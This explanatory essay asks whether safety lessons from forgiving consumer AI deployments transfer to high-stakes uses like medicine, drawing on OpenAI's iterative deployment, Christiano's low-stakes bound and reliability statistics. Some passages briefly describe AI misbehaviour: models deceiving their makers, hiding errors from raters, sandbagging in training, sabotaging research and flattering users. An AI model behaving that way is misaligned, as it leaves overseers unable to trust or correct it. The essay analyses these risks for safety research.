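# Do safety lessons from forgiving consumer deployments carry over to high-stakes domains?

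## What is the strategy of starting where mistakes are cheap?

Many AI developers first release a new system to consumers in *forgiving deployments*, uses in which a wrong answer does little harm, such as drafting an email or suggesting a recipe. They watch how the system fails, fix what they can to make the next version safer, and release that stronger version to more people. Developers call this cycle *iterative deployment*. After several rounds, they or the companies that buy from them put later versions to work in *high-stakes domains*, such as medicine and transport, where a single error can kill someone or cause irreversible loss.

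The fullest public account of the strategy is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. It applies the strategy to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI would deploy less powerful versions first to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, and people could work out what they wanted from the technology "while the stakes are relatively low".

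That argument is mostly about moving from a weaker model to a stronger one. Moving from an easy use to a demanding one is different, and it can happen without any change to the model. For example, a clinic can start asking about patients' symptoms using the same chatbot its staff used last week to plan the office party.

### From GPT-2 to the "continuous world"

The history begins with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. It could write a coherent page on a familiar subject, though getting a good sample took a few tries and some samples described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried the company, including misleading news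 articles, impersonation and automated spam. Because of these concerns, OpenAI published only a much smaller version. The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

In May 2019 OpenAI named the method "staged release". It meant publishing a family of models gradually, so that people could assess each one and the effects of its release before the next came out. OpenAI released four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes the intervals as time for analysing risks and benefits as the models grew.

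OpenAI used the intervals between releases to study the model's risks. By August it had partnered with four research organisations to examine the full model before publication. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, and OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious. It still planned to publish the full model, but said that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change the plan. Neither changed it. In November OpenAI reported that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and cited the small difference as a reason to go ahead. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI said it had seen "no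 strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

The caution had a mixed reception outside OpenAI. Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that many academic researchers thought the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise to MIT Technology Review. He said that a field that might one day build AGI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and would have to create them where none existed.

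From June 2020 OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-3, a larger successor to GPT-2, through an API, an interface that lets outsiders send requests to a model without holding a copy of it. OpenAI could now see what customers were doing with a released model and cut them off. ChatGPT followed in late 2022, and by early March 2025 OpenAI had published a rationale for this practice. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of how AI progresses. In a "discontinuous world" AGI arrives as a sudden jump, and the only way to prepare is to practise by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. The company wrote that it had treated GPT-2 this way. In a "continuous world" AGI is one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, and a developer makes the next one safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

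Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had co-written the 2019 announcement, objected. Nolan reports that he praised most of the post but said it rewrote the history of GPT-2. Brundage wrote that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which made the launch "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, and that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution. He said that caution was not based on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. He was most troubled by the burden of proof he saw in the new account, under which concerns count as alarmist without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and the company should otherwise "just keep shipping".

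The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account. They describe stages, feedback between the stages and conditions for stopping. They justify the delay by citing spam and disinformation, and don't mention a sudden leap. Clark's remark about generating examples for the day of AGI gives the company's later account some support, since it describes a rehearsal. OpenAI's chief executive has since moved partway towards Brundage's view. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

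The harmless outcome does not show whether the caution was warranted, because nobody could have known it in February 2019. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his blog post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the purpose of iterating was to test the theory that nothing bad would happen, and to do so while OpenAI could still turn the model off. This slightly overstates OpenAI's control. It could hold back the next size of the model but could not recall the sizes it had already published, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 on their own. Still, if the delay was a mistake, it held the model back for nine months, whereas a mistaken release could not have been undone. Given what OpenAI knew at the time, that seems reason enough for the delay.

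### Why developers do it, and when OpenAI says it would stop

The main safety argument is that tests miss what real users do. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that the company spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before its public release, but that laboratory work still cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. The best evidence comes from the first two years of the API. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) says the company had prepared mainly for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. Because earlier campaigns had relied on long misleading articles, the company capped the length of the model's output. It then caught hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.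 A pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on violations of the company's rules. Academic benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, also often failed to reflect the misuse the company was seeing. This kind of evidence covers only the misuse that a company detects, and the same post asks what kinds of incident OpenAI might still be failing to detect.

OpenAI also argues, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and put regulation in place. Society would benefit in this way even if the developer learned nothing from its users. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that a gradual rollout may expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them.

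Releasing early also brings a developer data and money. Answers that ChatGPT's users flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for improving GPT-4's accuracy, which OpenAI put at 40% above the previous model's. Safety research could also have commercial value. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow users' intentions, began as work on long-term safety, and OpenAI found that developers overwhelmingly preferred it. Mowshowitz says the primary effects of releasing ChatGPT included bringing OpenAI capital and attention and turning the company towards products. These benefits don't make the safety argument false, but they would give a developer reason to release early even if the safety lessons were worth very little, so the strategy's popularity is poor evidence that it works.

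Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer deploys very often and changes little between releases, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. OpenAI partly concedes this, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Trager was speaking of differences between systems, but the condition applies equally to differences between uses. Even when models improve gradually, a customer can switch from writing advertisements to adjusting drug doses in an afternoon.

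OpenAI has always allowed for an exception to this strategy. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. The 2025 statement lists the alternatives: testing in secure settings, deploying in constrained environments, giving access only to trusted users, or releasing tools an AI has developed but not the AI itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal rulebook for severe risks, makes the exception a formal rule. The company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the requirement also covers development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

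The exception mattered in practice in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was starting one launch with a limited preview for trusted partners, at the US government's request. Consumer feedback can't help with harm that occurs before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August because the risks of building and testing models internally had grown.

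### Four properties of a forgiving deployment

A use is forgiving when a typical error does little harm, people can see that it has happened, they can reverse it, and there is a *human fallback*, a person who can notice the error and correct it before it does harm. Alignment researchers have a stricter, formal notion of low stakes, in which no small number of decisions can matter much. The table scores one everyday error from each of four kinds of system.

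| Error | Cheap? | Visible? | Reversible? | Does a person catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot recommends a restaurant that closed last year | Yes: a wasted trip at worst | Yes: the user finds a locked door | Yes: the user eats elsewhere | Often, if the user checks before setting out |
| A driver-assistance system follows an old lane marking towards a barrier | No | Yes, to a driver who is watching | Only in the moments before impact | Yes, if the driver is alert |
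| A medical device that reads chest scans misses a small tumour | No | No: the result looks like a healthy scan | Partly, if a later scan finds the tumour in time | Only if a doctor also reads the scan with care |
| An update to a shopping website breaks the payment button | Fairly: some lost sales | Yes: orders fall within minutes | Yes: engineers restore the old version | Yes, but after some customers have met the fault |

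The scores depend on how a product is used. If a parent asks the same chatbot how much medicine a feverish toddler can take, a mistake could seriously harm the child and might not be noticed until it is too late. The driver-assistance system is tolerable only because a person is watching, so all its scores depend on that person's attention. With the scan reader, how hard errors are to notice may affect the developer's learning more than how much harm they do, since the developer can't fix failures that go unreported.

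The website does well without anyone checking each transaction because its engineers can perform a *rollback*, returning all users to the previous version. Some other consumer products lack that option. Stability AI planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, first as a hosted service and later as downloadable weights (the file of learned parameters that lets anyone run a model). According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. After the leak, the company could correct its own service but not the copies people had downloaded.

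### Three kinds of lesson

"Learning from deployment" covers at least three different things that a developer might carry into a high-stakes domain.

A *finding* is a distinct way a system fails, discovered in use, together with its fix. For example, OpenAI discovered that people were using GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products, and then worked on detecting this. A finding is useful in another domain if the same failure can occur there and the same fix still stops it, and engineers can often test both directly. But they won't discover failures that consumer use never triggers. Millions of conversations about restaurants and homework will not show how a model behaves when two laboratory results contradict each other.

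A *track record* is a measured failure rate over a known amount of use, such as one harmful answer per million conversations. GPT-2's nine months without strong evidence of misuse don't meet this definition, because OpenAI didn't know how often the model was used or what people did with their own copies. Even a proper track record describes a system only under the *operating conditions* in which it was measured, meaning the mix of users, inputs and surroundings. The rate may be higher or lower under other conditions, and a hospital can't tell which from the old figure. The measured rate may also be low partly because users caught errors themselves without reporting them.

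A *habit* is a working practice. OpenAI listed several in 2022, including starting with a small group of users, limiting how fast any customer can use a model, and reviewing safety incidents afterwards. Habits look like the most portable of the three because they are not tied to any one failure, but they can depend on the forgiving conditions in which they developed. Clark's defence of the GPT-2 release rested on something like the hope that habits would carry over. OpenAI was more guarded, noting that its lessons were most relevant to others who deploy through an API. In a *staged rollout*, for example, engineers give a new version to a small share of users and widen access only if nothing goes wrong. With a faulty payment button, this limits the damage to a few lost sales, which the shop may recover the next day. Sending a faulty scan reader to only one hospital in a hundred also harms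 fewer people, but the engineers see nothing in its results that would make them stop, and restoring the old version cannot undo the months of tumour growth in those patients.

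## When is learning from mistakes enough to make a system safe?

A developer can rely on learning from mistakes if the mistakes are tolerable and it can correct them in time. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulates dangerous technologies, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) gave two conditions for trial and error to work well: errors must be "bearably mild", and intelligible feedback must arrive fairly promptly. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expressed a similar idea mathematically.

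Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than its developer needs to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, retraining changes its behaviour before anything irreversible happens. Christiano wanted to separate the search for a good training objective from the harder problem of preventing rare disasters, and was not writing about product launches, but the definition also fits any system whose makers plan to fix problems as they appear.

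### Christiano's bound

The formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that one decision can cost. It is the gap in value between the best and worst outputs the system could give at that moment, supposing that it behaves well ever afterwards.
- k is the *feedback delay*, counted in decisions. The developer can train the system on everything up to one decision before the system makes the kth decision after it.
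- T is the total number of decisions.

The target is to keep the system's total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, within some fixed multiple of ρk√T, written O(ρk√T). This limit grows more slowly than the number of decisions, T, so the permitted average loss per decision shrinks as the system is used. With 100 times as many decisions, the permitted total is ten times larger, so the permitted average falls to a tenth.

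The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. Christiano says the bound is meaningful only when ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

Suppose a shop's chatbot decides on refunds of up to $20, and makes 10,000 decisions before engineers can notice and fix a fault. Then ρ is $20, k is 10,000 and ρk is $200,000. The shop would lose that much only if every decision were wrong by the full $20. A fault that affects one request in a hundred would cost at most $2,000. A large retailer could absorb either loss.

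The full bound is less reassuring. If the fixed multiple is 1, the bound on losses over a million decisions is $20 × 10,000 × 1,000, or $200 million, but the chatbot would lose only $20 million if it got every decision wrong. The bound drops below the loss from getting every decision wrong only after k² decisions, or 100 million here. Actual losses may be far below the bound, but the shop's manager would learn more from ρk.

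Even ρk is easy to underestimate. ρ is the cost of the worst thing the chatbot could do, which may be much higher than that of a typical error. It is $20 only if the payment system blocks larger refunds and the chatbot can't do other harm, such as revealing a customer's address. The delay can also be longer than it looks. Customers will complain if the chatbot wrongly refuses them a refund, but few will report a refund they didn't deserve, so a fault that makes the chatbot too generous could last well beyond 10,000 decisions.

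Now suppose that software reads 200 chest scans a day for a group of hospitals, with no doctor checking its results. A missed tumour comes to light after about six months, so k is about 36,000. If an update introduces a fault that causes a fatal miss in one scan in a thousand, about 36 patients will die before the developer can make the first correction. More will die if nobody recognises the pattern as soon as the cases appear, and recognising it is a separate statistical problem.

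Faster feedback would not be enough to make this use low-stakes. If the developer learned of every error immediately, k would be 1. The bound would still permit 1,000 deaths over a million scans, again with a fixed multiple of 1. The software could improve steadily and meet Christiano's target while killing patients at a rate no hospital would accept.

### What the bound takes for granted

Christiano assumes for his argument that the developer has a perfect objective, one that scores every output by its true effect on everything that follows. He acknowledges that nobody can do this, partly because the right decision may depend on facts that take years to emerge. The refund shop can come close by checking a sample of decisions against its purchase records. If it trained the chatbot on customer satisfaction instead, the chatbot would learn to refund everyone who asks.

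The proof also requires convex losses. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model is doing, and training adjusts the model in small steps to reduce it. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so steps that keep going downhill lead to the bottom. Neural network losses don't have this simple shape, but Christiano still expects something like the bound to hold for them, as long as training can find a well-behaved model about as easily as a badly behaved one. He said the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this, and that he would revise his view if new evidence contradicted it.

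Under these assumptions, a change in the system's inputs is not a serious problem. The model does badly until the developer retrains it on the new cases, and each error in the meantime does little harm. Moving a model from shopping to medicine also changes its inputs, but patients would be the ones harmed by its errors before retraining.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the assumption that every mistake is recoverable. It multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each decision instead of adding up losses, so small risks accumulate quickly. A system with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe each time has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions, and about one chance in 22,000 of getting through 10,000.

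In their model, the system can ask a mentor what to do before it acts, as an AI doctor might ask a human one. They proved that, in general, a system must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. This holds even when the added risk of applying the mentor's answer for one case to another is at most proportional to how different the cases are. But if the mentor's way of deciding is also simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the extra risk and the rate of asking can both fall towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the result to systems that must also pursue other rewards. The system mostly follows a standard learning algorithm but asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

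These results make the human fallback more demanding for a developer entering medicine. The person has to advise the system before it acts, because the harm may be irreparable. The developer also needs a reliable way to identify unfamiliar cases, which may be most cases just after a move from shopping to medicine.

### How the loop of trial and correction breaks

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) accepts that trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works well in most technical fields. If it also works for AI alignment, he writes, "we probably survive", so he thinks safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails. It could fail because AI suddenly becomes much more capable, or because a system behaves well to deceive its makers. Both cases were already familiar, and most of the essay concerns simpler failures.

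The most basic way that learning from mistakes fails is that problems become hidden. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, and customers suffer from faults that nobody records. Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, may fix some problems but also rewards the model for errors that raters systematically overlook. This can happen even if the model isn't clever and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. In Christiano's terms, k has no limit for a problem that stays hidden, because the correction never comes.

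People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works and publishes the plans without thinking to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory would have had to run a large-scale test for decades to discover the harm. Morone and Woodhouse similarly report that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some 25 years to accumulate, and that evidence against lead and asbestos took longer.

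A third failure comes from optimising what is easy to measure. Wentworth quotes an earlier essay by Christiano on this point. Trial and error can show how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether he should. A police force can reduce reported crime without preventing any crime. In a consumer example from 2025, ChatGPT flattered users for a time after an update that gave weight to their approval. Shortening the feedback delay doesn't help, since frequent retraining only moves the system towards the wrong target faster.

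Wentworth asks whether his argument proves too much, since organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity has survived. He replies that such problems often come out only after a disaster, and that it was hard to kill everyone with twentieth-century technology. This is a reasonable answer about extinction, but it also implies that society has so far been able to withstand the harm from its hidden problems, which is roughly what Christiano's definition requires.

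His case against RLHF is strongest where ratings are the developer's only source of information. The refund shop can audit its payments without relying on customers' opinions of the chatbot. Someone checking the scan reader could compare its results with later diagnoses, but would have to wait months for them and would need access to patients' records.

### Can developers make the conditions forgiving?

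The AI researcher Beren Millidge objects that Wentworth treats whether iteration works as fixed, when developers can do a great deal to change it. Millidge thinks solving a major scientific problem without experiments is close to impossible, so most of the hope lies in making iteration safer, even if it is dangerous. Developers could contain their models better and learn as much as possible from weaker ones. They could also reserve some tests that they never train against, and abandon the whole process if a model fails one.

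This last proposal directly addresses the problem of hidden faults, because training can't teach a model to pass a test that isn't used in training. A team can easily lose this protection by adjusting the model after each failure until it passes, because the reserved test then in effect becomes part of training. Millidge suggests scrutinizing models more closely if they have gone through more rounds of adjustment, much as statisticians demand stronger evidence from someone who has tested many hypotheses.

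Morone and Woodhouse reached much the same view in 1988. They advised decision-makers to make problems more suitable for trial and error when they are not already. Their best example is research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the mid-1970s, many people feared that altered bacteria would escape from laboratories and cause epidemics. The authorities prohibited the riskiest experiments and set containment requirements for the rest according to their danger. Scientists then deliberately tested worst-case scenarios, and the authorities relaxed the rules as results came in.

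Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that this was the easiest of their five cases, since scientists could contain the hazard and test it in a laboratory. Pesticides began with few such protections. Regulators and farmers learned from dead bees, damaged soil and sick factory workers, and Morone and Woodhouse found that this worked better than they had expected. They attribute part of the success to the ecosystem being more forgiving than anyone could reasonably have expected. The good record of pesticides also covers only the United States. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people.

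In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) apply the same approach to an advanced AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They use Christiano's definition and design the AI's surroundings to meet it. The AI works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. During the work, a second AI challenges the first one's answers and actions in a debate, and the developers use the results to keep retraining the system.

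Isolation and resets limit the harm any one decision can do, while frequent retraining shortens the feedback delay. The remaining errors could still add up to serious harm, so developers making this argument treat every error as if it had the worst possible outcome and check whether the total would be tolerable. Buhl and colleagues say nobody can yet make a strong safety case of this kind, partly because developers can't confirm that a model isn't deliberately underperforming during training. They also say their argument about retraining fails in a high-stakes context, where even a few errors could cause great harm.

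Developers can cut an AI off from the world when its product is a research paper that people can check before using it. A surgical robot can practise on anatomical models, but it is useful only when it operates on patients. In almost any field, developers can design tests in which mistakes do little harm, but they can't always limit the harm from mistakes in actual use.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms (2025) makes a more limited challenge to Wentworth. He imagines a very careful team trying to improve, step by step, a roughly human-level AI that has been imperfectly trained to accept correction. He agrees that the plan would probably fail but denies that anyone can know it would. He puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in capability, 50% from deception or hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about the goal. Treating these as independent, he multiplies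 the chances of avoiding each and gets about an 11% chance of success. He describes the estimate as thinking out loud, and it is best read as an expression of his uncertainty.

Harms asks whether plenty of other fields face equally awkward problems and make progress anyway. Wentworth replies in the comments that they mostly don't, because some fields avoid the difficulty and the rest stagnate or fake their progress. One of Wentworth's examples of avoiding it is a field where enough customers can recognise a fault for the market to punish it. This helps explain why consumer products improve so quickly, since their users can see many of the errors. But Wentworth's answer is too pessimistic about medicine. Patients have rarely been able to judge their own treatments, and doctors have still made progress by running controlled trials. Researchers can produce feedback that customers don't supply,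 though this takes time and money.

### When the first error may be the last

Political scientists had already argued over how far society should rely on trial and error. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Aaron Wildavsky defended resilience, by which he meant learning from errors how to recover in better shape. He contrasted it with anticipation, or trying to prevent harm in advance. He believed that governments had come to demand "trial without error", forbidding new things until someone could prove them safe. He argued that this gives up the benefits of new technology, including ways to reduce existing dangers. He also thought that people must "sample the unknown in small doses" to stay able to cope with surprises.

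Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book and several others, reports that he preferred anticipation only where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. This rule bases the choice on knowledge, whereas Christiano's definition bases it on damage and delay. The two approaches conflict when a danger is both poorly understood and irreversible. Wildavsky's rule then favours resilience, but people cannot recover from an error that kills them. His advice about small doses is sound only if the doses are in fact small, meaning that ρk must be low.

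Short also argues that much of the gain in public health came from discovering hazards through careful monitoring, which governments might not have done under Wildavsky's preferred policies. He adds that Wildavsky focuses on total benefits and gives little weight to who receives them and who is harmed. This matters a good deal in medicine, where a developer may learn from an early death how to make later patients safer, but the patient who died doesn't benefit.

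Wildavsky's argument also relies on spreading risk. He held that a system becomes safer when its parts take risks and some of them fail, and that backups help if they fail independently. Hospitals that all use the same model lack that protection, since one fault can affect every copy at once.

*The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) recounts that a group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected Wildavsky's view of trial and error as the best way to manage risk. They studied organisations that seemed to do far better than expected at dangerous work: the American air traffic control system, a Californian electricity company and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. Two of the researchers, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, wrote in 1991 about organisations in which the first error may leave no chance to try again. The idea challenged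 existing theory because, according to *Organizing for Reliability*, scholars of organisations had treated learning by trial and error as a basic assumption.

Such organisations can still learn from mistakes if they find ones that do no serious harm. Many dangerous industries now have voluntary systems for reporting mistakes, which Bourrier traces partly to the Berkeley group's influence. Pilots and air traffic controllers also practise emergencies in simulators, where they can learn by trial and error without endangering anyone, as Morone and Woodhouse point out.

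The Berkeley studies are weaker evidence about which practices produce safety. The researchers chose organisations for their excellent records and did not set out to compare them with a large sample of others. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued that accidents are inevitable in some complex systems, accused the researchers of getting too close to the people they studied. Gene Rochlin, a member of the group, worried that the label "high reliability organisation" suggested a fixed standard of performance, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. Hospitals have since adopted the label, although the group had meant it for organisations that society does not allow to fail at all.

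## How much can a long consumer record prove about rare failures?

A developer that wants to sell its system to hospitals will point out that the system has answered millions of questions from ordinary users, with no reports of serious harm. This record is evidence, and a hospital can work out how much it proves with simple arithmetic. It often proves less than the hospital would hope about very rare failures, and it may prove almost nothing about a different use.

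### The rule of three

Suppose that a system has the same chance, p, of failing each time someone uses it, and that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. Its chance of getting through n uses without failing is then (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a long run without failures would take a lot of luck. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that gives the run less than a 5% chance, so the highest value they can't reject is the solution of

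(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after n uses without a failure, a user can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. If the refund chatbot handles 3,000 requests without a mistake, it might still get one request in a thousand wrong. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

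In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, at the American research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Their benchmark was the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

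A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, because it would have three deaths on average over 275 million miles. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars.

At one point, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, their death rate could still have been 200 times that of human drivers. Trained operators also almost always sat behind the wheel during developers' tests, ready to take over, so a clean record partly reflected the operators' skill.

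Common failures are much easier to measure. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would show that a fleet does no worse. A consumer record can be just as informative about frequent errors. But RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many were on the road. By then, people near the cars would already be exposed to the risk that the developer is trying to measure.

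### When the target is a billion hours

Engineers set stricter targets for equipment such as aircraft controls. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, they would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure, which would take a single copy about 340,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for ten billion hours on average before it failed. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and one failure would give them only a very rough estimate of the rate.

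Developers who fix faults as they find them can't necessarily avoid the wait by projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli made such projections for six programs, using data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, it would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only about once in 100 trillion inputs, so at ten inputs a second, finding it would take some 340,000 years. The estimates for the other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All the estimates assume, generously, that a trend seen over a few repairs would hold for many more. A developer whose chatbot improves with every release faces the same difficulty, because steady improvement doesn't show that the chatbot has become safe enough for a particular job.

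Systems that receive inputs slowly are an exception if engineers can test them quickly. If a system has to respond only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, reaching the same target takes just 16 days of testing. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. Software that reads medical scans, for example, can work through old cases much faster than patients arrive, but someone still has to find out which patients really had tumours.

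Adding backups doesn't easily solve the problem either. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify assuming independence at such low rates, because checking it would require the same impossible amount of testing. The assumption looks even weaker for AI systems that share a model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A hospital that used one copy of a chatbot to check another would gain less protection than if the copies failed independently.

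Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also published a study of the problem in 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) cites both 1993 papers for the finding that statistics alone can rarely justify enough confidence in safety software. It adds that assessors usually also need to know how the software works inside, though this knowledge is rarely enough by itself either.

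Past success only weakly predicts a longer run of success. Suppose an observer treats every possible failure rate as equally likely, then watches a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without one is one half, and the chance that it will run for another 10,000 is one in eleven. To be confident that the system will keep working for a long time, the observer needs either a much longer record or some other reason to trust it.

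Consumer products can build up a very long record. If 100 million people each use an assistant for half an hour a day, their combined use reaches three billion hours in two months. Two months without a known disaster would show that the assistant is among the most reliable machines ever built only if someone would have noticed every failure. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to people who use the assistant in much the same way.

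### The same system in a harder job

A failure rate is an average over everything that people do with a system:

failure rate = Σ P(condition) × P(failure | condition)

A system's overall failure rate is how often each condition occurs times how often the system fails under that condition, summed over all conditions. Moving to a new domain changes how often the conditions occur, so the overall rate can change even if the system stays the same.

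Suppose that an assistant fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary inputs and 1 in 50 hard ones. Only 0.1% of consumers' inputs are hard, so their overall failure rate is

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.02 ≈ 0.00012, or 0.012%

In a hospital where 20% of inputs are hard, the rate is

0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0041, or 0.41%

The same assistant now fails about 34 times as often, or once in 245 uses instead of once in 8,300.

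Consumer feedback could also lead the developer to fix the wrong things. Ordinary inputs cause about 83% of the failures that consumers see, so a sensible developer would work on those first. But eliminating all of them would reduce the hospital's failures by only 2%.

A record with no failures has the same weakness. If the assistant handled a million consumer inputs without failing, the rule of three would put its failure rate for consumers below 3 in a million. But only about 1,000 of those inputs would be hard, so the limit for hard inputs alone would be 3 in 1,000. The hospital's overall rate could therefore be as high as 6 in 10,000, which is 200 times the limit for consumers.

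Developers can get a better estimate by counting failures separately for each condition. If they can recognise hard inputs in their logs, and know how common such inputs are in the hospital, they can recalculate the failure rate for the hospital before deploying there. They still need enough examples of each condition, and the new domain may bring conditions the old one lacked, as when Waymo's robotaxis moved from city streets to freeways. Hospital cases may also be hard for reasons that don't arise in consumer questions, in which case the consumer failure rate for "hard" inputs doesn't apply to them.

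Europe lost its Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 after engineers reused software that had a good record on the earlier Ariane 4. The new rocket flew a different trajectory. *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013), a set of notes posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, includes the observation that the software performed exactly as specified and that this destroyed the rocket. More successful Ariane 4 launches would not have revealed the danger, because none of them would have followed the new trajectory.

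### What "proven in use" requires

From 2008 to 2010, Loebl helped the American nuclear regulator assess a proposal to use existing software in new reactors. The company proposing this argued that the software had run for four or five decades without a failure. If it had run for 50 years at a single site, the rule of three would rule out only failures more frequent than one every 17 years. Experience at many sites would strengthen the argument, provided someone had recorded every failure and the software had done similar work.

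Engineers have formal rules for judging claims like this. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems and software that protect people from dangerous equipment, for example by shutting down an overheating chemical reactor. It allows engineers to treat a component as *proven in use* if its history is good enough, even if its makers didn't develop it to the standard. In its guidance on software, IEC (2000), the International Electrotechnical Commission, asks for:

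- an unchanged specification, with exact version numbers
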